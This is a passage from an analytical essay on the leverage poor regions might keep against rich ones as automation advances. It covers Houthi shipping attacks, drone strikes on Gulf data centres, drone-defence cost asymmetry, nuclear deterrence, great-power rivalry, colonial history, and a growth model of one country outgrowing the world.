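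The cost to rich countries was noticeable but small. The price of shipping a container at short notice peaked in mid-2024 at levels not seen since the pandemic, which UNCTAD attributes mainly to the Red Sea attacks. Seaborne trade still grew by 2.2 per cent that year, according to UNCTAD's first estimate. Measured as weight times distance, it grew by 5.9 per cent, so the average tonne travelled only about 3.6 per cent farther. Egypt suffered much more. It lost an estimated 7 billion dollars in canal fees in 2024, according to a scholar whom Mereja cites.

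Force did not reopen the route. American warships often shot down cheap drones with missiles that cost about 2 million dollars each. In March 2025 the United States began a seven-week bombing campaign that cost more than a billion dollars. The campaign ended with a truce in which the Houthis agreed to stop attacking American ships. Two months later they sank two more merchant ships.

The Houthis have since learned to choose their targets more narrowly. On 20 July 2026 they announced a "selective embargo", and their later statements said that ships without Saudi links could pass safely, according to Gulf News' *Bab al-Mandab ship traffic shows signs of recovery* (2026). In October one container ship broadcast that it had a Chinese owner and crew, according to The Maritime Executive's *Shots Fired at Chinese Containership in the Red Sea*. Much like strike leaders, the leaders of such a blockade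 can aim it at one opponent, tighten it, and offer to end it in return for a deal. In November the Houthis promised to spare Saudi ships once Saudi Arabia stopped its attacks and its own blockade.

Saudi Arabia has had more to fear than Europe has. Houthi drones and missiles reportedly reached a refinery in the Saudi capital, about 500 miles from Yemen, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Reports Attack South of Bab el-Mandeb*. The United States helped the Saudis pick targets but reportedly declined to join the fighting.

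The Houthi campaign shows that a very poor territory can obstruct a major trade route for years. It is weaker evidence that poverty drives people to do this, because the Houthis fought over Gaza and Yemen's war rather than the world's distribution of income. They also relied heavily on Iranian weapons and a coastline beside a narrow strait, and very few poor regions have either.

### Attacks on data centres

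On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud-computing company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon divides its Emirati operation among three groups of buildings so that customers can keep working if one group fails. The drones knocked out two of the groups at once, disrupting banks, payment companies and a taxi service.

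The sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers had lost data permanently.

Attacks like these can cost far less than the defence against them. Suppose a drone costs $30,000 and does $100 million of damage if it gets through. If defenders shoot down 99 of every 100, the attacker spends $3 million for each hit. If the defenders fire one $2 million missile at each of those 99 drones, they spend $198 million. Firing is still worthwhile, because letting all 100 through would cost them $10 billion. But including the damage from the one hit, the defenders lose almost $300 million, about a hundred times what the attacker spends.

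Iran is a large state with its own arms industry, and its targets were across the Gulf. A data centre in Ohio would be much harder for a poor country to reach. Distance doesn't fully protect a target, though. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia in trucks and hit bombers at air bases, one of them over 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The victim of such an attack would probably retaliate, and a poor government might struggle to survive that.

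### Weapons that could do far more damage

Poor countries have already built nuclear weapons. Pakistan tested its bomb in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and neither has been invaded since. But the threat has not made their people rich. Between 1995 and 2008, during years of negotiation over North Korea's weapons, the United States gave the country about $1.3 billion in aid, or about $4 a year per person. Nuclear weapons seem to be much better at deterring an invasion than at making an enemy share its income.

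*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists biological weapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that rapid technological progress could bring. If AI lowered the skill needed to make such weapons, small groups might obtain weapons that only states can build now. A small group that can hide would be harder to deter than a government, because it has much less to lose than a government with a capital and an army.

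An engineered disease would nevertheless be a poor choice of weapon for poor regions to use against rich ones, because it would probably kill more people in the poor regions. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of Covid vaccine, compared with about three in four in rich countries. Leaders who care about their own people therefore have a strong reason not to start an epidemic, but this would not restrain a group that didn't care.

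### What rivalry among the rich would change

Poor countries can get help more easily when rich ones compete for their support. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when the country took a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The rise was larger in years when the Council had important business. The Soviet Union supported Cuba for three decades, buying its sugar at generous prices, and in 1962 it placed nuclear missiles there. Cuba lost this support when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its economy shrank by about a third.

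Rivalry between powers can also bring war to a poor country. In Angola's civil war, which lasted from 1975 to 2002, the Soviet Union and Cuba armed one side, the United States and South Africa backed the other, and at least half a million people died. When foreign governments lost interest, Angola's oil and diamonds paid for the fighting. A poor country with something two powers want may therefore gain a generous patron, be invaded, or experience one after the other.

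The danger to the rich country's rulers is that an ally could supply what a poor region lacks. The Houthis would have been far less dangerous without Iran's help. By giving a poor region modern drones and satellite data, a rich rival could attack through it without admitting responsibility, and the poor region would suffer most of the retaliation.

### When the stronger side acts

A sudden gap in military strength may be more dangerous to the poor than to the rich. European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine tenths by 1914. In Sudan, the balance changed within thirteen years. In 1885 a Sudanese army led by the religious leader known as the Mahdi captured Khartoum from a British general. In 1898 a British and Egyptian force with machine guns, gunboats and a new railway fought the army of the Mahdi's successor at Omdurman. The British and Egyptian force killed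 more than 10,000 men in a morning and lost about fifty. Comparing the two battles exaggerates the effect of the new weapons, because the garrison at Khartoum had been starving. But if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts, a shift that took thirteen years in Sudan would take about sixteen months.

Milanovic thinks conquest helped widen the income gap, since the countries that industrialised first also gained the strength to colonise others. He quotes Adam Smith, who wrote that superior force had let Europeans "commit with impunity every sort of injustice" overseas. Smith hoped the weaker peoples might one day grow strong enough for mutual fear to protect them.

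Rivalry among colonial powers sometimes helped weaker regions resist conquest and sometimes caused it. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from several competing European countries, including Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Elsewhere, European governments often seized land mainly to keep one another out. Automated powers may therefore not leave a region alone just because it has nothing valuable. A single dominant power probably would, but two rivals might each fear that the other would build a base there. Any protection that rivalry provides can also be temporary. Italy returned to Ethiopia in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and took the capital in seven months, while the other powers did little to stop it.

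A leading country might also gain the same dominance without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers an economy in which machines build more machines and speed up research. If the growth rate rises in proportion to output, then output after t years is

Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose one country begins with 60 per cent of world output and grows by 6 per cent a year, while everyone else together has 40 per cent and grows by 4 per cent. After 15 years the leader has about 86 per cent of world output, and after 16 and a half years it has 98 per cent. The formula soon gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period.

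Davidson argues that the leader must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade with one another and grow faster as a group. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives 73 per cent, whereas multiplying the share itself would give an impossible 200 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

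Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and German engineers could then use American AI to build robots in Germany. Blocking this would take a huge effort that a democracy might not make. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might make it, since it could use obedient AI systems to control trade. An automated ruling class would therefore be more able than most governments to outgrow the rest of the world. A reader of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong thinks secrets would leak much less once AI systems did all the research, and that even a small nation could then outgrow the rest if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

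Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and deliberately leaves out military action. This omission matters because countries that expected to become powerless within fifteen years would have reason to attack while they still could, and the leader would have reason to disarm them first. The leader's allies might also hesitate to help it, because if 51 per cent of the world economy can leave the other 49 behind, a majority within the winning group could later do the same to its partners.

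### Which kinds of pressure would survive automation

Automation would make migration less of a threat to rich regions, even though more people would want to leave poor ones. Machines could patrol borders continuously, and employers would no longer lobby for foreign workers. Attacks on merchant ships would also do less harm if rich regions made nearly everything at home. Guerrillas could destroy an occupier's drones for years without provoking a mutiny like the one that ended Portugal's colonial wars in Africa.

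Mineral exporters would have more leverage while the number of robots was growing quickly. Suppose a tenth of all robots wear out each year and their owners recycle all the metal in them. If the number of robots grows by 2 per cent a year, recycling can supply about 83 per cent of the metal for new ones. If the number doubles every year, recycling can supply only 9 per cent, and mines must provide the rest. But this dependence would also give a rich country more reason to seize the mines, and the country would no longer need local miners to run them.

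Sabotage would probably become more dangerous, because a rich region would rely on data centres and power stations for its police as well as its income. An attack that disabled them might give rebels inside the country a chance they otherwise lack. Highly destructive weapons could also become easier to obtain, though better detection and medicine might offset some of the risk. Help from a rival power would matter even more than it does now, because poor regions would struggle to build modern weapons alone.

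Any of these attacks could also strengthen the owners at home. People who feared foreign drones would have good reason to support an automated army, and its commanders could later turn it against them.
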